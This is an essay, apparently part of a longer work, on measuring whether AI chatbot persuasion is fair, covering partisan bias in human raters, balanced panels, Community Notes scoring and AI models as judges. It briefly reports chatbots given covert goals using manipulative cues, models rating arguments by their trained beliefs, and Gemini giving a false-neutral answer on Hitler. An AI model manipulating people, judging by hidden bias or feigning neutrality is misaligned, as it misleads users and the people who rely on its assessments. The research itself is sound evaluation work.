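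Better discrimination does not necessarily reduce myside bias, because an assessor can rank the arguments for one side correctly and still mark them all down. A warning could also make assessors suspicious of everything, so a researcher who adapts it to manipulation should include some transcripts without manipulation and check that the warning doesn't lower their ratings. The warning should appear on transcripts from both sides so that it doesn't act as a label for one of them.

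Surprisingly, when the researchers in the second study placed the arguments in a hostile partisan context, participants relied less on their prior beliefs and gave lower ratings to arguments they agreed with, and partisan bias did not increase. Deleting a persuader's insults to make a transcript look neutral might therefore make assessors more lenient towards their own side, and it would also remove evidence of how the persuader behaved.

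Giving assessors more information is more promising than asking them to think harder. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested both as ways to weaken the influence of party cues on opinions. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, factual details about the policy weakened that influence in two large experiments with American adults, while demanding more mental effort made no significant difference. The strength of the effect varied by issue. The fact-checkers' findings would be the equivalent of those policy details for assessors who have to see that the chatbot argued for cameras.

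## Politically balanced panels and how their ratings are combined

Hiding from assessors that a chatbot argued for police cameras can mean removing too much of the conversation. A researcher can instead accept that assessors will lean towards their own side, and recruit both supporters and opponents of the cameras so that their leanings offset each other. Such a balanced panel has equal numbers from each side, or gives each side equal weight. Balancing the panel changes the combined rating but doesn't make any assessor less biased.

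### What balance does to the average

Suppose the left-directed transcripts in a swapped-direction study really are d points fairer than the right-directed ones. Left assessors add their bias, b_L, to that gap, and right assessors subtract theirs, b_R.

Left assessors report: d + b_L

Right assessors report: d − b_R

A balanced panel reports: d + (b_L − b_R) / 2

The balanced panel gets d right only if the two biases are equal. Otherwise, half the difference between them remains in its estimate. In the invented ratings for the swapped-direction study, left assessors scored the left-directed transcripts 1.4 points higher than the right-directed ones, and right assessors scored the left-directed transcripts 1.0 point lower, so the panel's estimate depends on how many assessors it has from each side.

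| Share of left assessors | Reported advantage of left-directed transcripts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 42% | about 0 |
| 30% | −0.28 |
| 0% | −1.00 |

For example, the sum for the 70% panel is 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 0.68. Opinions are the same in every row, but a researcher could find that either side's chatbot persuades more fairly by choosing whom to recruit.

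As in the swapped-direction study, the balanced panel's 0.2 could still mean either that the left-directed transcripts are slightly fairer or that the left assessors are more biased. The equal averages in Ditto and colleagues' pooled experiments don't show which explanation is correct. If the transcripts are equally fair, a panel that was 42% left would give the right answer, but a researcher who knew the biases well enough to choose that figure could subtract them instead.

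A balanced panel is still worth having. As long as each side favours its own, the error left after averaging is at most half the larger bias. If the transcripts are equally fair, the error is 0.2, compared with 1.4 or 1.0 for a panel drawn from only one side.

### Quotas, weights and moderates

Picking assessors at random from an evenly divided population does not reliably produce a balanced panel. With ten assessors, the share from the left has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, enough to move the reported gap by 0.38. A quota of five from each side prevents this imbalance.

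If the researcher already has a lopsided panel, she can weight it by averaging each side separately and then taking the midpoint. Weighting 70 left and 30 right assessors this way gives 0.2 again, but with less precision, because the result relies heavily on the smaller group. The panel is then worth about as much as an evenly split one of

4 / (1/70 + 1/30) = 84 people

If a panel has 95 raters from one side and 5 from the other, weighting the two sides equally gives a result only as precise as that of a balanced panel of 19. Weighting also assumes that the five are typical of their side, which is doubtful if most people on that side declined to take part.

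A panel can also look balanced by one measure but not by another. In August 2023, AllSides, which rates the political slant of news outlets, surveyed 1,181 people about five outlets. The respondents included 252 Democrats and 256 Republicans, but when asked about their own leanings, 391 placed themselves on the left and 436 on the right. About 34% of those on the left chose "Left" over "Lean Left", while 21% of those on the right chose "Right" over "Lean Right". If people with stronger views are more biased, equal numbers from each side would not have cancelled the bias. Quotas should therefore cover the strength of people's views as well as their direction.

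More than half of the AllSides respondents belonged to neither major party, so a panel without such people is a poor guide to how the public would judge a transcript. Moderates can also reduce the leftover bias. If they make up a third of the panel and are unbiased, a third of the difference between the two sides' biases remains instead of half. But independents are not always neutral. In *The partisan penalty*, people who only leaned towards a party also marked down the other party's reasons. The researcher should ask independents which way they lean on the issue, and report the undecided as a third group.

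On some issues, party does not predict stance well. Suppose 60% of left-leaning and 80% of right-leaning residents support the cameras. A panel with 50 people from each side would then contain 70 supporters and 30 opponents. This panel would look politically balanced but be as lopsided on the cameras as the 70% panel in the table. Quotas should be based on the assessors' stance on the cameras, with party as a second check because party labels can also affect ratings.

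### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

The best evidence that balanced groups can judge well comes from fact-checking. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared professional fact-checkers' ratings of 207 news articles with those of politically balanced crowds of different sizes. The articles came from a set that Facebook's algorithms had selected, largely because they were likely to be misleading or were spreading widely. Three fact-checkers researched every article. The crowd ratings came from 1,128 Americans recruited online, who each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half of them also saw who had published each article.

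The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. Ratings from the lay crowd that saw the publisher's name correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58 when each article had eight lay ratings, and at 0.66 when it had 22. The fact-checkers agreed less on political articles (0.56) than on others (0.69), but the crowd matched their average about equally well on both.

This comparison flatters the crowd slightly. An average of three fact-checkers contains less random error than one fact-checker's rating, so it is easier to agree with. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the others at 0.62, the expected correlation with their average would be

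0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

Twenty-two people reading headlines can nearly replace one additional professional. Ten such readers cost about 90 cents per article.

The experiment is weaker evidence for balancing the crowd politically. All-Democrat crowds agreed with the fact-checkers more than all-Republican crowds did, but not significantly more than balanced crowds. Including Republicans therefore did little to lower agreement, and it means critics can't object that one party produced the ratings. But balanced crowds were no more accurate than all-Democrat crowds, at least by the fact-checkers' standard. That standard is disputed, since 70% of Republicans in a poll that Allen and colleagues cite thought fact-checkers were biased. If the fact-checkers did lean left, Democrats would have agreed with them more for that reason alone.

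In a later review, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) concluded that groups of laypeople can identify misinformation effectively. Their intuition, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, is that in many contexts people's biases and errors "will tend to cancel out when aggregated". Random errors cancel in any large group, but political biases cancel only if they are opposite and about equal. Allen and colleagues expected partisans to distort their ratings symmetrically.

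Researchers could also compare these crowds' ratings with those of people who had looked up the facts. No similar standard exists for whether persuasion was fair, so it is harder to show that a balanced panel judges legitimacy correctly.

### When both sides see the same slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people from both parties to judge what AI models wrote about politics. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written each one.

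Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. Republicans thought the slant was larger. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

The make-up of the panel matters much less when both sides report a gap in the same direction. Suppose Republicans put a model 1.0 point left of neutral and Democrats put it 0.3 points left. Any mixture of the two groups gives a result between 0.3 and 1.0 points left, so the panel's make-up can affect the size of the measured slant but not its direction. If the two groups' gaps were +1.4 and −1.0, it could affect both.

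In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall described a later round that covered major models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left slant in three of five models. Partisans rated answers that leaned their own way higher than other people did, which looks like myside bias. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a perceived slant clearly higher in quality. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a ranking.

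An openly one-sided argument can use fair means, so slant is not the same as unfair persuasion. People can also agree that a wrong answer is neutral. Harrison mentions this weakness, and it is one reason to use the method mainly for questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, rather than factual ones.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

Averaging counts favourable ratings the same whether they come from one side or both. Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections and context to misleading posts, gives more credit to notes that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other, an approach called bridging. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the system under its original name.

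Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it, and is the score that decides publication.
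- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

This is close to the regression for a swapped-direction study, except that Community Notes infers raters' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom instead of asking about their politics.

Two invented notes illustrate the effect. Suppose μ and i_u sum to 0.2 for every rater, and raters on the left have a position of 0.8 and those on the right −0.8.

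| | Left raters who found it helpful | Right raters who found it helpful | Plain average | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Broadly liked note | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.5 | 0 |

For a left rater of the partisan note, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, which matches the 90% of left raters who liked it. The partisan note has the higher plain average because most of its raters were on the left, but the broadly liked note has the higher i_n.

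The table ignores one more feature. To avoid publishing poor notes, the algorithm penalises large values, and the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n (0.15 against 0.03). It therefore explains as much approval as it can by shared viewpoint before crediting the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculated that the penalty now works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. The broadly liked note would need 36 real ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40:

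0.5 × 36 / (36 + 8.97) ≈ 0.40

In the 2022 version, the scoring had five steps:

1. Remove notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. Fit the formula to the remaining ratings.
3. Give each note a provisional label: helpful if i_n is at least 0.40, not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower, and "needs more ratings" in between.
4. Remove raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written poor notes.
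5. Fit the formula again and assign the final labels.

Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging-based scoring with a simple rule that accepted notes if at least 84% of raters found them helpful. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, Democrats found the notes chosen by bridging about 3 percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about 10 points. People who saw those notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, compared with 22% for the simple rule's notes. The researchers had used this same survey to choose the algorithm from several candidates, so its advantage may be partly due to luck. In the next survey, the reduction was 26%, although that survey also included notes with lower scores. Nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the notes helpful.

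### Why most notes never appear

X has since added more scoring models, and in July 2025 it began letting AI systems write notes, which people still rate. It still uses the basic formula and the 0.40 threshold, but a note's position on the viewpoint scale must now also be within 0.5 of the centre. Laprevotte examined 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or about 11%. Meta, which built its own version from X's public code, reported publishing about 6% of notes in September 2025.

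Many of the notes that users never see would have been useful. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. Users never saw the note on 74% of these posts. Another study it cites found that notes took an average of 26 hours to be published, by which time most people who would see the post had already seen it.

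A shortage of ratings, as well as disagreement among raters, keeps notes from being published. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other test in the basic model and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Most of these notes received no further ratings after three days. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its support is stronger than that of at least five notes X has already published. In a simulation on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. Randomly chosen raters found them about as helpful (86% favourable ratings) as the notes that only X's system had published (87%), but less helpful than X's published notes overall (91%).

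A researcher who pays assessors can avoid the shortage by assigning enough of them to every transcript. She should also assign the transcripts at random, because volunteers who choose what to rate may seek out opponents' work to mark down.

The single scale of viewpoints is a more serious problem for panels. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found two main divisions. One was between left and right. The other, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was largely independent of the first. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided them least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since they also scored lower on i_n when the model included both scales.

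A panel balanced by party could therefore still be one-sided about a chatbot that cites health officials or government statistics, if most of its members trust those institutions. A researcher could ask panelists how much they trust the relevant institutions and set quotas for that too. An algorithm could find the divisions without anyone guessing them in advance, but it requires many ratings per person, and the main division it finds may be irrelevant. An expert who advised the Oversight Board suggested that raters in some country might divide mainly over a football star.

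Researchers should also be careful about copying the rule that removes unreliable raters, because it could remove an assessor for being the only one to spot a manipulative line. In 2022, the filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) notes that people who mark a note as helpful may get negative feedback if the system later labels it unhelpful. Such measures can deter careless or malicious raters, but they also give honest ones a reason to guess how others will rate.

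### Four ways to combine a panel's ratings

Suppose equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the cameras judge three chatbots that argue for the cameras. The table shows the percentage of each side that calls the persuasion fair, using invented numbers.

| What the chatbot does | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Dana's daughter | 90% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
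| Recites arrest figures | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Asks the same question five times | 20% | 16% | 18% | 16% |

**Averaging** ranks the chatbot that mentions the daughter first. This method uses every rating and is easy to explain, but an average of 65% could come from mild approval by everyone or from enthusiasm on one side and objections on the other.

**Requiring agreement** ranks the chatbot with the arrest figures first. Community Notes requires agreement indirectly, but a panel with known sides can do so directly by measuring approval within each group, as in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The simplest rule is to give each transcript the lower of the two sides' scores, as in the last column.

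This rule needs larger panels than averaging does. If 60% of each side would call a transcript fair, and the researcher requires a majority of five raters from each side, the transcript passes only about 47% of the time. With 25 raters from each side, it passes about 72% of the time.

The agreement rule also needs a way to handle disputed cases. Community Notes withholds a note until enough people from different camps support it, which is reasonable when the main worry is publishing something bad. Legitimacy verdicts have no equally safe default. If a developer treats persuasion as fair unless both sides object, it will ignore a tactic that only the targeted side has noticed. If it treats persuasion as unfair unless both sides approve, either side can condemn any chatbot it dislikes. It is better to label each transcript as agreed fair, agreed unfair or disputed. Transcripts with too few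 ratings should have a fourth label to keep them separate from disputed ones. X doesn't make this distinction, and its "needs more ratings" label covers both notes that divide people and notes that few people have read.

**Reporting each side separately** keeps the most information. Readers can see that the daughter divides the panel and that the repeated question annoys nearly everyone. They can also calculate the average or apply an agreement rule themselves, while they couldn't work out each side's figure from an average alone. But separate figures don't settle what a developer should do about a disputed transcript, and partisans may quote only their own side's figure.

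**Deliberation** lets assessors explain what they noticed. Martin could tell Priya why he doubts the arrest figures, and she could point out that he has misread a line. But discussion also makes people's errors less independent, and Little and Nunnari's results suggest that having to argue a side can make people more biased. Discussion doesn't always produce agreement, either. Allen and colleagues had their three fact-checkers discuss substantial disagreements in a trial of 20 articles, and found that they disagreed for considered reasons, not because of misunderstandings or sloppiness.

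Sharing evidence among raters takes less work than holding a debate. Resnick et al. (2021), in *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation*, had liberal and conservative raters judge 374 articles under three conditions. Some raters only read the article, some searched for evidence themselves, and some saw links that other raters had found. A researcher could collect the passages that each side objects to and show them to all the raters.

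For most studies of AI persuasion, the best choice is to publish each side's results separately, with the balanced average as a summary. If assessors discuss a transcript after rating it, the researcher can record who changes their rating and why. An agreement rule suits decisions where a wrong accusation would be especially harmful, such as whether to publicly name a chatbot as manipulative.

### Errors that both sides share

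A bias that both sides share survives every one of these rules. If both groups overrate the left-directed transcripts by c points, the balanced panel reports

d + c + (b_L − b_R) / 2

and c remains even if the political biases cancel perfectly. The Community Notes formula would credit it to i_n, because it looks like agreement between people who usually disagree. The Oversight Board warns that two opposing majorities may share a prejudice against a minority, and that this prejudice could itself become the "bridge" that gets a harmful note published.

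The same could happen with a legitimacy verdict. Suppose the chatbot persuades Dana by hinting that people from a small immigrant community are behind the thefts at the station. If supporters and opponents of the cameras both distrust that community, both may see nothing wrong with the hint. Including members of the community on the panel would help, but a few people have little effect on an average, so the results need to show their ratings separately. A written list of tactics can also help. Akbulut and colleagues' list includes maligning other groups, so an assessor who follows it has to consider the hint even if it doesn't bother her.

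If raters on both sides disliked chatbots, they would give lower ratings to both left-directed and right-directed transcripts. The gap between the two sets of ratings could still be right, but every transcript would look less fair than it was.

The midpoint between two camps can also be wrong. Suppose officers check 90% of the cameras' matches before stopping anyone. Supporters believe they check all of them, and opponents believe they check half, so a balanced panel's average estimate is 75%. If a rumour then convinces opponents that officers check none, the average falls to 50%, although officers still check 90%.

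AI models can make a similar mistake when they try to be neutral. Hall recalls in *AI's Political Architecture* that in February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the answer up to the individual. On a question of fact, the panel needs the fact-checkers' findings, because adding assessors from both sides would only give a more precise estimate of a midpoint that is wrong.

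## AI models as assessors of persuasion

A balanced human panel needs supporters and opponents of every policy, with enough of each to read every transcript. An AI model has no party affiliation and can read thousands of transcripts in an afternoon. But training gives a model something like beliefs, and it can replace the panel only if these don't affect its verdicts.

### One added word

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether AI models' prior beliefs affect how persuasive they rate arguments. They had 15 models rate persuasiveness from 1 to 7, using 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, in matched versions taking opposite stances. The simplest arguments were assertions that gave no reasons. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, while human raters gave both a 1. The model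 credited the second with "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although it was a single sentence.

Assertions that matched a model's training scored up to 3.4 points higher than their opposites, more than half the scale. Some outscored well-crafted arguments for the other side.

The human baseline shows that models fail an easy test, since a sentence without reasons gives human raters little to be biased about. People might not do better than models with a full transcript, because Deans-Browne and Singmann found that people's beliefs strongly affect how they rate real arguments.

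Telling the models to judge rhetoric alone did not help. Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, and none removed the bias for harmful or false claims. Explicit instructions to set agreement aside made it worse in 35–43% of conditions. In 88% of the failures involving high scores, the model wrote that the assertion lacked evidence but still rated it highly, often because it was generally accepted. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model applied the right standard.

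To find when the bias arises, the researchers tested Tulu 3, an open model, after each of three stages of training. After the first, in which the model imitates example answers, the gap for false claims was 2.44 points. It rose to 3.29 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and was still 3.14 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data rather than the training method. That is plausible, but each stage changes both the data and the method, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

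### A person who does not exist

A model that favours true claims about bleach might do so only because they are true. To rule this out, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They trained one copy of a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents that praised him and another on 836 that criticised him.

After the praise, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and ratings of strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. After the criticism, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are the largest shifts, and the researchers report average shifts of about 1.0 to 1.7 points.

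No fact about Anvik could make either copy more accurate than the other, so training alone must have changed the ratings. The documents did give each copy some reason to think well or badly of him, so the Bayesian objection still has a little force. But the model had to rate the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart", and the documents added no reasons to that sentence. Training involved up to 500 passes through the same documents, so a few favourable articles among billions would presumably have much less effect. Bias is still a concern when a company trains a model on its own publicity and then uses it to assess the company's chatbot.

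### Debates, opinions and newer models

Zahraei and colleagues also had seven models score essays and debates on 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. In the debates, two speakers argued opposite sides using the same speech structure, and the researchers swapped the speakers' order to check that it did not explain the result. The table shows the acceptable side's advantage over the harmful side, in points.

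| Model | Bare assertions | Well-written essays | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The four models look about equally biased on assertions but differ widely on essays and debates, so a test on one kind of text poorly predicts a model's bias on another. Asking OLMo to give its reasoning first raised its gap in debates from 0.36 to 2.86.

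Nearly all of these large effects concern harmful or false claims, where most assessors would agree about which side is right, unlike with police cameras. Zahraei and colleagues also report the bias for the dataset's 473 subjective claims, but the 3.4 points and the failure of all four prompts come from the harmful and false claims and should not be assumed to apply to police cameras.

Some of their other tests come closer to matters of opinion. GPT-4o mini declined to answer whether atheists or Jews are more moral. But when the researchers asked it to rate how persuasive "Atheists are moral" was, it gave the sentence a 5, and gave the same sentence a 3 for Muslims and a 2 for Jews. These are single examples from one model, but they show that a model that refuses to take sides may still give uneven ratings. People in both parties perceive a left slant in most companies' models, so a similar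 preference between political positions would not be surprising.

Most of the models tested were small open ones, and all are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The leading models may still have the problem, since DeepSeek v3.2, probably the most capable model tested, had one of the largest gaps on harmful assertions (2.51), and the tiny Qwen3-4B had the smallest (0.78). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges are less swayed by padding and by the order of two answers. But those biases concern the form of an answer, and a model could lose them and still be swayed by its own beliefs.

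A model may also ignore the fact-checkers' findings that a researcher supplies. When a document contradicted their training on a false claim, Gemma-2-9B followed its training 90% of the time and OLMo did so 19% of the time. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes a similar failure when models grade answers against a supplied reference, and common changes to the prompt did not fix it.

### Counting manipulative cues

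Akbulut and colleagues had a model mark which of their eight manipulative cues appeared in each chatbot message from their public-policy conversations, a narrower task than rating persuasiveness. The model found at least one cue in 30.3% of messages when the chatbot was instructed to use the cues, and in 8.8% when the chatbot had only a covert goal.

The researchers first tested the model on clear examples that two to five experts had labelled, and it was right 94.8% of the time. They then collected harder messages, mostly flagged by an earlier version of the model, and had two people label each. The model agreed with them only 57.3% of the time. On a small sample, experts agreed with the model more than with lay raters, but this agreement was still weak (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

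Akbulut and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had learned a more stable, conservative standard. It could equally mean that nobody had a clear standard for the hard messages, where an assessor's own views can most affect the judgment.

The model was validated separately for each cue, but not for each side the chatbot argued for. This matters because a model, like a human assessor, needs a view on the issue to recognise some cues, including appeals to fear, which were among the most common.

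High overall accuracy could hide a political lean. Suppose that chatbots on each side of the camera debate write 1,000 messages, and that 100 on each side contain an appeal to fear. The model assessing them catches 95 of these on one side and 70 on the other, and raises no false alarms. It is right about 1,965 of the 2,000 messages, or 98%, yet one side appears to use fear in 9.5% of its messages and the other in 7%. Akbulut and colleagues' chatbots argued both for and against each policy, including live facial recognition, so their conversations would be good material for checking whether a model has such a lean.

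### Did the reply change anyone's mind?

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) compared models with people on whether persuasion worked. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed it. Each pair had one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. The researchers showed eight models one reply at a time.

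In the first-person condition, each model played the poster and said whether the reply had changed "its" view. The models were wrong in 41.1% to 46.1% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their chance-corrected agreement with the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with each other much more than with the posters.

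In the third-person condition, the model was an outside observer who predicted the poster's reaction, which is closer to an assessor's position. All eight models became more likely to say that the reply had failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most:

| Errors, as a share of all judgments | Playing the poster | Observing |
|---|---|---|
| Said a failed reply had worked | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| Said a successful reply had failed | 8.0% | 38.2% |

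Its total error was nearly the same with both prompts, but anyone using it to count successful persuasion would get a far higher figure with the first.

The human labels come from the posters themselves, and no human observers made the same predictions. Observers might also have done badly, since it is hard to predict from one post whether a stranger will change their mind. The study therefore shows that models are poor substitutes for the person being persuaded, but not that they are worse than human assessors. It also tests judgments of whether persuasion succeeded, and a model could get those wrong but still recognise a threat or a guilt trip.

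### Panels of several models

If one model is biased, a researcher might try several from different companies. This works only as far as their errors differ. When n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 judges. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been on fewer than one. Cleverer ways of combining the votes barely helped.

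Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models made the panel's errors more varied, but its majority vote was no more accurate than that of the original three.

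Panels of different models can reduce some biases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that such panels were less biased on average than single models in rating sentiment and toxicity, and that adding the second model helped most. It did not test political persuasion, and neither did Kohli or Hossain and colleagues. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, however, every model leaned the same way on harmful claims, so a panel of those models would look unanimous but still be biased. Averaging the twelve model versions whose scores they list would leave a gap of about 1.8 points.

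### Models told to take a side

A researcher could instead try to recreate a balanced panel by telling one copy of a model to judge as a Democrat and another as a Republican. Such instructions do produce disagreement. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 leading models play jurors and found that the ideology assigned to a juror strongly affected how severely it judged the defendant.

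Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, asked six small models to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. About half of the tweets used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear.

| The model plays | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with them |
|---|---|---|
| A left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
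| A typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| A right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The simulated partisans gave plain tweets nearly the same ratings but differed by a full point on loaded ones. The gap was smaller for news articles. The gap on loaded tweets could be myside bias, if those tweets mostly favoured positions that the models associate with the right. It could also reflect a stereotype that right-wing users like slogans. Antelmi and colleagues did not match tweets for and against the same position or compare the models with real partisans, and endorsing a message is not the same as finding it fair.

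*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated judges with the people they imitated. Sixty-eight Americans with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged whether claims were true after talking to AI advisers. GPT-4o then judged the same exchanges, with or without each person's demographic details and beliefs. When a single adviser argued for one side, as in most persuasion transcripts, adding these details raised GPT-4o's agreement with the person from 52% to 65%, where chance is 50%. When two advisers debated, the details made little difference (68% without, 66% with). After debates, the simulated judges were also more accurate than the people (up to 78.5%, compared with 70.1%), which would be useful for fact-checking but means they did not reproduce the human panel's mistakes.

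Models may also simulate one party's members less accurately than the other's. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) found that models matched Republicans' survey answers less closely than Democrats' in most settings, even when given long invented life stories. The two sides' simulated biases might therefore not cancel out.

### Checking a model before relying on it

No published study appears to have asked models, with or without an assigned party, to judge the fairness of matched persuasion in both directions. A researcher could run this test cheaply, but using a single model would be like using a panel drawn from one side. If the model rates the case against the cameras 0.8 points fairer than the case for them, that case may have been argued more fairly, or the model may be biased against the cameras.

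Models have one advantage over people, who can't forget the cameras once they have read about them. A model can rate the original and then, in a fresh session, a version about "Measure X". If the 0.8-point gap shrinks to 0.1, the wording specific to cameras accounts for most of it. Assessors from both sides could then read the passages whose ratings changed most and decide whether a relevant fact or a preference had affected the model's ratings.

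For now, it is safer to use a model to find passages for people to judge. It can quote each line that might contain pressure or an appeal to fear, and Priya and Martin can both decide whether the label fits. They should also read a random sample of the messages it did not flag, with equal numbers from each side, because otherwise they would not notice if the model overlooked one side's tactics.
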